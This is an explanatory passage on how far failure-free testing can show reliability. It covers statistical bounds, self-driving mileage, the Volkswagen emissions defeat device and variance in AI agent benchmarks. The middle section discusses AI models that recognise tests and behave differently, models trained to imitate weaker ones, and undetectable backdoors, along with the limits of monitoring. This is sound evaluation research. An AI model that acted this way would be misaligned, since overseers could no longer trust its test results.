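where R is the time one test takes, K the rate at which the system receives inputs in service, t the length of the mission and P the failure probability allowed for the whole mission. K × t is the number of inputs in a mission. If there are few of them, each can carry a larger share of the permitted risk, and testers can measure a larger risk sooner. With tests that last a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years, one that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days.

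Butler and Finelli warn that this is less promising than it looks, because a flight-control computer takes at least ten inputs a second and nobody can slow it down for testing. Systems that act rarely also tend to do more work each time, and testers still have to decide whether each answer was right. A reactor's shutdown system is a favourable case, because real emergencies are rare and testers can simulate thousands of them.

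### What a clean record implies about the next period

People usually want to know whether a system will get through the coming year, and a limit on its failure rate does not tell them. Bayes' theorem can. Start by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and update that view after n clean trials. The probability that the next m trials are also clean works out as

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

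When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. With no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published this result in 1993. To be 95 per cent sure that the system will run for a year without failing, people would need to have seen it run for about nineteen years without failing.

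Littlewood and Wright used the same starting assumption to decide what the utility should do if its software failed during the test. Their method counts both the failure and the successes before it. The obvious rule, fixing the fault and repeating the same test, would leave both out. The first test has 4,602 demands. If the software fails on the first demand, the next test requires 6,634 demands without a failure. A failure on the 1,000th demand makes that 5,635, and a failure on the last makes it 2,033. They do not allow for the possibility that the repair introduces a worse fault.

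### Self-driving cars and evidence from outside the test

In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. According to its *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a car would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as American drivers. This is the rule of three applied to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Fortune (2016) reported that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. By the same rule, that distance without a death could not exclude a rate 200 times the human one.

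RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, wanted to count other evidence too, such as simulations and checks of backup systems. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the assessor must state before the test how plausible every possible failure rate is. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on these judgements, and most of them would be guesses.

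Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90 per cent confident that the car meets an engineering goal of ε deaths per mile. Many different sets of prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. If θ is the prior confidence and p the rate she wants to claim, her confidence in the claim after n miles without a death is at least

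θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it. A car that misses the goal has a rate barely above p, so the miss is as hard as possible to detect by testing.

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers and the claim at no worse than human drivers. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence in the goal then needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10 per cent prior confidence, she needs 476 million. With 95 per cent, the formula requires no miles, because she already has the confidence the test was meant to provide. The method cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test. It also loses its advantage over RAND's method once deaths occur. To claim a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers after 43 deaths, RAND's method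 requires about 5 billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues' conservative method requires 79 billion even with 90 per cent prior confidence.

So somebody has to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and check by ordinary means. That amounts to understanding part of the mechanism. For an opaque system with no such backup, an assessor could look at how often similar systems have turned out well, but would have no argument based on this system's design.

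*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to airliners. An aircraft type may make 10^8 or 10^9 flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. Those tests cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but together with evidence from development, they may support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the extra experience supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six.

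Self-driving cars have expanded in stages too. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had. The mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND assumed that the car would not change and that nobody would be killed, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

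The same record supports some claims much better than others. Waymo estimates that over about 220 million miles up to March 2026, its cars had 94 per cent fewer of these serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 47. That implies about three crashes instead of about fifty, a difference far too large to be luck. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would not have given 95 per cent confidence that the cars were less deadly than the average driver.

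These are the company's own figures, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. On an engineering mailing list, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, listed further weaknesses of mileage arguments. Koopman (2025) observed in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience, and that the human accident rate is itself hard to determine.

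### What has to be true of the trials

3/n is correct only under certain conditions, which Koopman lists. One is that the inputs in the trials match the operational profile, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two must be identical, not merely similar. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's operating records contain no such combination, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new customer's plant, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record.

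The profile includes surroundings that nobody regards as inputs. In another of their cases, developers had assured the assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Some of Layzell's evolved oscillators similarly depended on a nearby soldering iron, but the developers had written this software themselves and had tried to avoid the dependence on GPS.

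The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts test results only for the software version that produced them. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far earlier results could count towards a new version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above, and then receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no further miles. If she is 99 per cent confident, she needs 19 million more, and if she is 80 per cent confident, she needs 170 million more, which is more than twice the original distance.

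Evidence from an old environment can also add only limited confidence after the environment changes. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new environment. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to only about 90 per cent, and further old scenarios add very little.

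The rule of three holds only if each trial has the same chance of failure, whatever happened in earlier ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives two examples of programs that don't meet this condition. A program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit number can work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could have started on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed the next day. The rule of three would have put its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours. Running a million copies at once for an hour on any other day would not have revealed the fault.

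Daniels and Tudor accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they consider it unwarranted in most cases to assume that the chance of success is the same every time. They conclude that many software reliability models do not give trustworthy results. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically, but argue that failures in service still occur with some probability because nobody knows when a fatal input will arrive. Ladkin and Littlewood's argument seems right where its conditions hold. A reactor protection system, for example, can return to the same starting state after every demand, and the demands are usually far apart. The conditions fail for the counter and the leap-year fault, and a black-box tester may have no way to notice. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax the conditions by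 letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

Finally, the testers must recognise every failure. If they catch only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean trials limit the failure probability to 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. They may also need to record what kind of failure each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines monitors that decide whether to override a self-driving car. A log may show that a monitor failed four times without showing whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Telling the two kinds of failure apart is difficult, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what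 would have happened without the braking.

### A language model that keeps changing

A language model that its provider updates every few weeks can break all of these conditions. Most obviously, the provider may change the weights, the standing instructions or the filters around the model, and the failure-free record then describes a system that nobody uses any more. A buyer can avoid this if the provider lets her stay on a fixed version.

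The operational profile can change even when the version stays the same. Users bring new kinds of work as they discover what a model can do, and some deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. An attacker's inputs are not a random sample from any profile, so a failure probability measured on ordinary users does not predict how often the attacker will succeed. Thousands of representative trials can also miss a fault with a rare trigger.

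Whether the trials are independent depends partly on the tester. If she starts each trial with a fresh conversation, no earlier answer can affect it, unless the system is an agent that keeps notes or files between tasks. Test questions can also be too alike. If she makes 3,000 questions by changing the names and numbers in thirty templates, they may provide little more evidence than thirty questions would, and thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

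Recognising failures is often the hardest condition to meet, because a wrong answer can be fluent and an automatic check can miss it, as METR's study of code repairs showed.

Randomness in the model's answers does not by itself invalidate the 3/n bound. Ladkin and Littlewood consider only deterministic programs, but the derivation requires a constant probability of failure per trial, not the same output every time for the same input. A frozen model that chooses its words partly at random meets this requirement if the tester draws each prompt from the operational profile and generates a fresh answer.

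### Targets that tests can reach

Many uses can tolerate failure rates far above 10^-9. A firm that wants a model to route customer emails to the right department might accept one mistake in 1,000, and it can check 3,000 sorted emails in a few days. The reactor software needed only 10^-3 because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software. Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the system is used and how much harm each failure does. A service that answers a million questions a day and fails once in 10,000 will give about a hundred bad answers a day.

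The same arithmetic applies to systems that engineers can explain. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional programs, and a flight computer whose every line an engineer can read would need the same 342,000 years of testing if black-box testing were the only evidence. But the engineers of a conventional program can offer other evidence, and that evidence raises θ in the conservative calculation above.

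Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands can together meet a much stricter target if their failures are independent, because both will then fail on the same demand only once in a million. Butler and Finelli considered this assumption unjustified for software. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independent programmers wrote versions of the same program. Each version was very reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Two neural networks trained on much the same data could easily share mistakes too. To claim one failure in a million for the pair, a buyer would have to test them together in three million trials without a failure.

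## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

A test record without failures predicts how a system will perform in use only if the system behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. From the 2009 model year onwards, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma, in the official laboratory test but exceeded it many times over on the road.

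### The cars that passed in the laboratory

In the official test, the car stands still with its wheels turning on rollers while the driver follows a set pattern of speeds. According to Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues (2016), in *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*, the discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation. It decided to investigate because of reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road, and it hired a team at West Virginia University to take measurements in America. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work, report that they were awarded about $69,000.

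Gregory Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California, as reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides allowed by the standard, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. West Virginia University later identified both as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). The third car, a BMW, met the standard except on hilly rural roads.

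The same two Volkswagens were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half and a little over a third of the limit. Neither faults nor engine temperature explained the higher emissions on the road. The cars' computers reported no faults. The laboratory test includes a cold start, after which emissions are usually highest, whereas the road trips began with warm engines and should have produced lower emissions.

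The team also drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the standard, but they stayed below the standard on flat stretches with cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour. The car would have passed even a road test if the testers had chosen only those stretches.

These measurements revealed a gap but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars. Volkswagen first told the regulators that a software problem was responsible and that a voluntary recall could fix it. In September 2015, after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, the company admitted the truth. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes how software detected the official test and turned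 the emissions controls fully on only while the test lasted. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. According to the EPA's notice, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this, because the cars would have passed every time. The features that made the test fair and repeatable, such as its fixed pattern of speeds, also made it easy to recognise.

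Volkswagen's engineers had written the cars' software, so somebody knew what it did when the regulators asked. If a trained network also behaved differently when tested, there might be nobody who knew that it did.

A difference between a car's emissions in the test and on the road does not by itself prove that the car detects the test. Canis and colleagues noted that the International Council on Clean Transportation had found other diesels that exceeded the standards on the road, but that by February 2016 only Volkswagen had been accused of using software to detect the test.

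### How much a rare condition can hide

Srivastava's preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calculates how misleading a test can be when behaviour depends on a condition the tester cannot see. It compares two models that give identical answers except when the hidden condition holds, in which case one misbehaves. The condition holds with probability e for a test input and d for an input in real use. Loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an answer is, and L is the difference between the average loss when the condition holds and when it does not. The risks of the two models in real use therefore differ by d × L.

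Suppose a tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and has to estimate the risk in use. A single test can tell the models apart only if it meets the hidden condition, and the chance that all m tests miss it is (1 − e)^m. If they all miss, the two models produce the same record. She then has an even chance of picking the wrong one, and a wrong pick puts her estimate out by at least half the difference, dL/2. Multiplying these together gives

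average error ≥ (dL/4) × (1 − e)^m

for at least one of the two models, however cleverly she analyses the results.

Suppose the condition holds for one test input in a million but one real input in ten, and the bad model fails whenever it holds, so that L is 1. After 100,000 tests the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, which means the estimated failure rate has an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. This is a conservative bound, so the actual error may be larger. About nine times in ten the tester will see no failures, and she cannot tell from her results whether the true failure rate is zero or 10 per cent.

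From those 100,000 clean tests, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 failures in 100,000, which is more than 3,000 times too low for the bad model. The limit is wrong because the tests did not match the operational profile, although the rule's arithmetic is sound. The tester would need about 3/e tests, or 3 million, to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the hidden condition at least once.

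This calculation holds whether or not the system can recognise a test. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to somebody who lives where it snows all winter. For that driver, d is close to 1.

The bound above covers only random sampling, but a tester who thinks of snow can look for it. For a tester who chooses her inputs freely and uses each answer to decide what to try next, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (eL/4)(1 − me). With the same numbers it comes to about 0.0000002, which is negligible. To prove this bound, Srivastava scatters the hidden condition at random over all possible inputs, so that a deliberate search does no better than luck. But a condition scattered this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the large gap between d and e disappears.

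When the tester can choose inputs freely, restoring the large gap requires assuming that some functions cannot feasibly be reversed without a secret key. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions every day, but nobody has proved them. If the assumption holds, there are models that misbehave on every input in use, yet no tester with realistic computing power can tell them from safe ones. The inputs in use must also come from somebody who holds the key, which suggests deliberate collusion more than an accident. The result fails if the tester can compute the function herself.

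Srivastava contrasts this with a 2022 result about backdoors, which are hidden responses that somebody plants in a model during training. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, also under cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. So no general procedure for testing inputs and outputs can certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

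Both results show that such models can exist. Neither gives reason to think that ordinary training produces them, and Srivastava says so about his own bounds. His preprint is also unpolished, and a proof elsewhere in it still contains an abandoned calculation. But the bound for random sampling depends only on the few steps given above, and the snow example shows that its conditions can arise without cryptography.

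### Abilities that a test cannot rule out

Developers also test models for abilities they hope not to find, such as breaking into computer networks. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean that the model lacks it, that the tester asked in the wrong way, or that the model did not use its full ability. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means improving the prompts, tools and extra training that might bring out an ability. The usual view is that a test sets a lower bound on ability, and that more elicitation brings the bound closer to the model's actual ability.

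In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that part of the problem lies with the evaluator and that no amount of elicitation will remove that part. His theory represents every agent, whether a model or the person or program judging it, by which inputs it can tell apart. If an agent cannot tell two inputs apart, it must respond to both in the same way.

Suppose an examiner who can distinguish twenty shades of blue tests people by showing them cards. A candidate who sees only ten shades must give the same name to two cards that look different to the examiner, and will be caught if both come up. But if a candidate sees forty shades, she can answer as if she saw only twenty, and the examiner cannot tell. Even if the examiner uses every card, a pass shows only that the candidate sees at least twenty shades.

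Mahran proves a general limit on such tests using what he calls the echo test. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that input. Under his assumptions, a system can pass on every input if and only if it makes every distinction the evaluator makes, and no other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about those distinctions. A more discerning evaluator raises this limit, but trying harder to draw out the system's abilities does not.

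The theory concerns distinctions, which are necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input passes the echo test and can do nothing else. The theory also does not cover systems that remember earlier tests, and it shows only that a suitable imitation exists, not that a given model could work it out. Within those limits, it implies that evaluators who treat a failed echo test as a sign that a model is hiding its abilities will wrongly accuse every model that really is weaker than they are. They will also clear every stronger model that answers as their equal.

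Behavioural tests cannot detect a model that imitates a weaker one exactly, because the two behave identically. An inexact imitation can be detected, but only by an evaluator who can tell its replies from the weaker model's. Mahran cites work from 2025 in which van der Weij and colleagues trained models to reproduce approximately the ability profile of a weaker one. This gives the concern some experimental basis, although those models imitated a weaker one because researchers had trained them to. Mahran concludes that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, cannot rely on behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability unless it assumes that the model cooperated.

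Behavioural tests assume that a system behaves the same way when tested as it does in use. For ordinary products, this is so obvious that nobody states it. A bridge, for example, responds to a test load as it would to the same load from traffic. Anyone who tests a language model has to justify the assumption.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run. A single run cannot show how common such an increase is across models.

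Evaluators usually measure how often a model recognises a test by counting the times its written reasoning says so. This count misses any recognition the model does not write down, and it includes wrong guesses, where the model suspects a test but the request comes from a real customer. A model that writes "this looks like a test" may also behave just as it would have otherwise.

A system can also behave differently in a test without recognising it. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs did so in his test environment, although they were far too simple to recognise anything. How often models recognise tests is therefore not a measure of how often their behaviour changes. To measure a change in behaviour, an experimenter has to present the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare what the model does.

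Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave conditionally. It complied perfectly when the prompt stated openly that it was being evaluated, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. He calls the result an existence proof. It shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model deliberately, but does not measure how often models become like this without anyone intending it.

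Measuring a change in behaviour does not establish its cause. Santos-Grueiro separates incidental dependence, where a model has come to rely on some regular feature of the tests, from strategic dependence, where it pursues different objectives in different settings. He illustrates the difference with an imaginary agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails line the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in use, though the lava is just as deadly.

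Three different agents could pass the test. One avoids lava wherever it is. Another has learned to follow guardrails and gets lost without them. The third has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, so it keeps to the bridge when it sees many guardrails and takes a short cut across the lava when it sees few. All three have the same test record, and the last two may even fail on the same layouts in use, but those two would need different repairs. More varied training layouts should help the agent that relies on guardrails. For the agent that minimises steps, they might only change which layouts it treats as safe for a short cut.

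The distinction matters less to a buyer who only wants to know whether the next journey will end in lava. Santos-Grueiro's impossibility result covers both kinds of dependence, since they are indistinguishable within the test. The distinction matters more to someone predicting behaviour in a setting unlike both the tests and past use, because the agents' aims lead to different predictions there.

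### Making the test resemble real use

The most direct reply is to make tests so realistic that nothing gives them away. Santos-Grueiro's own mathematics supports this. Let I be the amount of information that everything the model can observe carries about whether it is in a test or in use, measured in natural units. Then the probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most

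√(2I).

If I is zero, behaviour cannot differ between tests and real use. Suppose the best possible guesser, given an even mixture of test and real inputs, could correctly tell which kind each input was 60 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between tests and real use.

This guarantee may be useful for a common fault, but it is weak for a rare and serious one. Even if the best possible guesser were right only 50.5 per cent of the time, the formula would allow a difference of one percentage point between testing and use. A model that never leaked a customer's data in testing could then do so once in a hundred requests in use. Tests would have to be almost perfect copies of real use to rule out a difference of one in a million. It is also not enough that people find the tests convincing, because the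 formula is based on the best possible guesser.

Testers can get closer by drawing their tests from real use, such as by giving a new version of a model a random sample of last month's requests. In Srivastava's terms, this raises e to the level of d. If the hidden condition holds for one real request in ten, a sample of about 30 has a 95 per cent chance of including it, whereas the earlier test needed 3 million requests. The tester does not need to know what the condition is, or even suspect that there is one, but she still has to recognise the failure when she sees it.

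Testing with last month's requests works well for a chatbot whose whole input is the text of a conversation. For an agent, the original task also involved files and websites. The tester has to rebuild these, and any flaw may show the agent that the task is not real. Last month's requests also cover only last month's uses, so they would not show how the system behaves for its first customer in a snowy region.

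Testers can instead change the test without warning. Within days of the Volkswagen announcement, the EPA said it would add screening for such software to its checks (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*), and CARB told manufacturers it would use enhanced test procedures. The EPA then tested all the 2015 and 2016 diesel car models on sale. In November 2015 it accused Volkswagen of using similar software in larger, 3-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. Volkswagen then told the agency that the software was in every 3-litre diesel it had sold in America since 2009. Unfamiliar tests worked against software that engineers had written to recognise one official procedure. A language model can use many more cues to detect a test, such as phrasing or an implausibly tidy set of files, so varying a few of them gives less assurance.

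Monitoring after release observes real use, so it doesn't have to imitate it. The road measurements of the Volkswagens were this kind of monitoring, and they detected what the laboratory tests had missed. Canis and colleagues point out that American rules provided for checks on cars already in service, while the European standards applied only when cars were produced.

What a monitor can observe matters more than how many monitors there are. On Mahran's account, an additional monitor helps only if it separates situations that the existing ones confuse, and two that draw the same distinctions are worth no more than one. A system that controls one source of evidence about itself can hide through it only what all the other sources miss, provided somebody compares them. The Volkswagens' own computers reported no fault, but they had no influence over an instrument sampling the exhaust. For a language-model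 agent, a log kept by the server it connects to can play a similar part, as long as the agent cannot alter the log. (Probes of a model's internal states are another possible source.)

Monitoring finds a fault only after the system has begun to do harm. Volkswagen began selling the cars in 2008 and did not admit the truth until 2015, by which time about 590,000 of them had reached American roads. Regulators could still order repairs and penalties, and the pollution had built up gradually, so stopping it late was much better than not stopping it. A provider can likewise withdraw a chatbot that starts giving bad advice. Monitoring offers much less protection if a single failure cannot be undone, such as when an agent publishes a confidential file or deletes the only copy of a database.

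## Results that change between runs and between trained copies

The Volkswagens passed the official test every time a regulator repeated it, but a language model may not give the same answer twice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to the open model Qwen3-235B, with all deliberate randomness switched off. They got 80 different answers, and the most common came back only 78 times.

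A model answered the same prompt a thousand times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". This is an example of run variance, in which the same weights and input produce different outputs. It did no harm here because both answers are true.

### Why an answer can change at temperature zero

A model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Above zero, the model draws a token at random, favouring the more probable ones. At zero, it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

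The scores come from very long sums, which computers calculate in floating-point arithmetic, keeping only a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine kept three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come to 1,250, because it would drop the rest. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeatedly shuffled and summed a list of eight numbers that should add up to zero, and got 102 different totals.

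Researchers traced the differences between runs to the way servers handle requests. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and its software divides up the additions in the model's calculations differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer one person gets can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the other requests are an input that nobody recorded. People often blame the graphics processors instead, because they perform many additions at once and might combine them in whatever order they finish. But when the researchers ran the same large multiplication a thousand times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

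The rounding differences are tiny. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they usually change nothing, because the same token still has the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, the differences can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards then follows from a different token.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that involve such sums so that each sum always runs in the same order, whatever the batch size. All thousand answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a thousand requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Answers are guaranteed to repeat only on the same combination of hardware and software. Another processor may give a different answer, though it will give that answer every time. Calculating with more digits can reduce the variation but is not guaranteed to remove it,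 according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Repeatable answers are not necessarily more reliable. A deterministic server would give each phrasing of a request its own fixed answer, and some of those answers could be wrong every time. If a rounding difference can change which of two tokens a model picks, a small change of wording can too, and two customers rarely word the same request alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models paraphrases of the same instructions and found that many of the models remained sensitive to the phrasing.

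### How much agents vary

An agent makes thousands of these choices in a row, and each one affects what it reads and does next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two agent programs at two temperatures and repeated each of the twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero.

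One of their examples shows how a small difference grows. The task was to add a method to part of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

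A range of a few points understates how much the results change between runs, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5 per cent every time (pass^5).

Three benchmarks from 2026 show the same pattern. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated 87 tasks with an agent running a Claude Sonnet model. *AgentLens* repeated 32 programming scenarios with GLM-5.1, chosen because it was good enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough to show variation. *ORAgentBench* repeated 107 planning and optimisation problems with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

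| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs of each | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 87 | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 31 | 15 |
| *ORAgentBench* | 107 | 3 | 47 | 14 |

In the AgentLens test, half of the scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others, but the overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of less than one point. That score alone would have made the agent look very consistent.

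### Two systems that both score 90

Suppose system A solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.9, independently every time. System B always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10. In a single run, B scores 90, and A usually scores between 84 and 96. If A also scores 90, the results don't distinguish the two systems.

Running the same 100 tasks a second time distinguishes A from B. A solves each task with probability 0.9, so on average it will solve 81 tasks both times, 18 once and one not at all. B will solve 90 both times and ten not at all. Over ten runs, A will solve about 35 tasks every time, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35, while B will still solve 90. A will almost certainly solve all 100 tasks at least once in those ten runs, while B will solve only the same 90.

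The better choice for a buyer depends on what she can check. If she can recognise a wrong answer, she can ask A again, and it will solve 99.9 per cent of her tasks within three attempts. Asking B again doesn't help. If she can't recognise wrong answers but can find out which ten tasks B fails, she can give those ten to somebody else and rely on B for the rest. She can't do this with A, since any of its answers may be wrong.

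Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on the customer service tasks of τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of single attempts but solved only 25 per cent of tasks in all of eight attempts. An agent like A, with a 61 per cent chance on every task, would have solved 0.61^8, or 2 per cent, of them all eight times, and an agent like B would have solved 61 per cent. So GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

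Individual tasks can come close to either extreme. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. GPT-6 Astra resembled B on one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026). The share of tasks it got right at least once in three attempts equalled the share it got right every time, so it must have got each task right either three times or never.

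### What to report

A single score leaves out most of this, so an evaluator should repeat every task several times and publish the number of repeats. If an agent solves a task c times in m runs, the usual estimate of its chance of succeeding k times out of k is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that solved a task in eight of ten runs has a pass^3 of 56/120, or 47 per cent. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three, is 100 per cent, because any three of the ten runs must include a success. The evaluator then averages each figure over all the tasks. A sensible value of k is the number of times the user needs the thing to work in a row.

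The average score needs an interval too, and it is easy to calculate one that is too narrow when tasks are run repeatedly. Ten runs of 100 tasks give 1,000 results. Treating them all as independent gives a score of 90 per cent, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. That margin is right for A, but B's last 900 results only repeat its first 100. B's margin for predicting its score on new tasks of the same kind must therefore be based on 100 results, which makes it about 6 points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) avoids this mistake by separating the variation between runs of one task, the differences between tasks, and the uncertainty in the final estimate.

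Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. Given the typical variation Bjarnason and his colleagues measured, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 2 percentage points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. A new model that beats the old one by 2 points on a single run of each may therefore be no better.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency separately from accuracy. They take each task's success rate p and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. On that scale B scores 1 and A scores 0.64, although both are right 90 per cent of the time. They ran each task five times with models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models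 have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more in which one they use. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one agent program for each, and other programs could give different results.

### Training the same system twice

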